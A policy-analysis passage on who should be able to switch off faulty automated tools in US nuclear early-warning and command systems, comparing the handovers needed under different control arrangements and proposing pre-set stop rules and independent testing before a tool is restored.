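The ranking depends on the tool. Suppose the Air Force, Navy and Space Force had each bought the same intrusion detector and installed the same faulty update. Under service control, the first service would need two handovers to switch off its own copy and two more to warn the other services, each of which would then have to pass an order to its own sites. That makes six handovers, compared with two if STRATCOM controlled the detector.

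However, a rule written in advance would save more time than any of these choices. If every crew could stop the sorter at its own site, the first site to stop would need no handovers. If a stop at one site also required all the others to stop, that site's crew could tell them directly, and each of the others would need one handover. The rule would work under all four arrangements.

The rule would sometimes make crews switch off a sorter that was working properly, but that would do little harm in normal conditions. Crews usually track about nine possible missile events an hour, which they should be able to examine themselves for a while. During a large attack the number could be far higher, so crews would need to know in advance which tracks to examine first.

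The other two tools need different rules. STRATCOM's planners could stop the bomber assistant and use their prepared options, although a new plan might take hours instead of minutes. The intrusion detector is riskier to stop, since an intruder might fake a fault to get it switched off. Crews should instead return to the previous version and keep it running while Cyber Command investigates.

Someone also has to decide when to return the sorter to service. The second false alarm of June 1980 happened because NORAD had left a faulty system connected. In a crisis, commanders would be under pressure to restore a tool they depended on, especially if they also controlled its approval. An independent test office would be more useful for this decision than in the first few minutes, because crews could work from the raw data while the office checked the repair.
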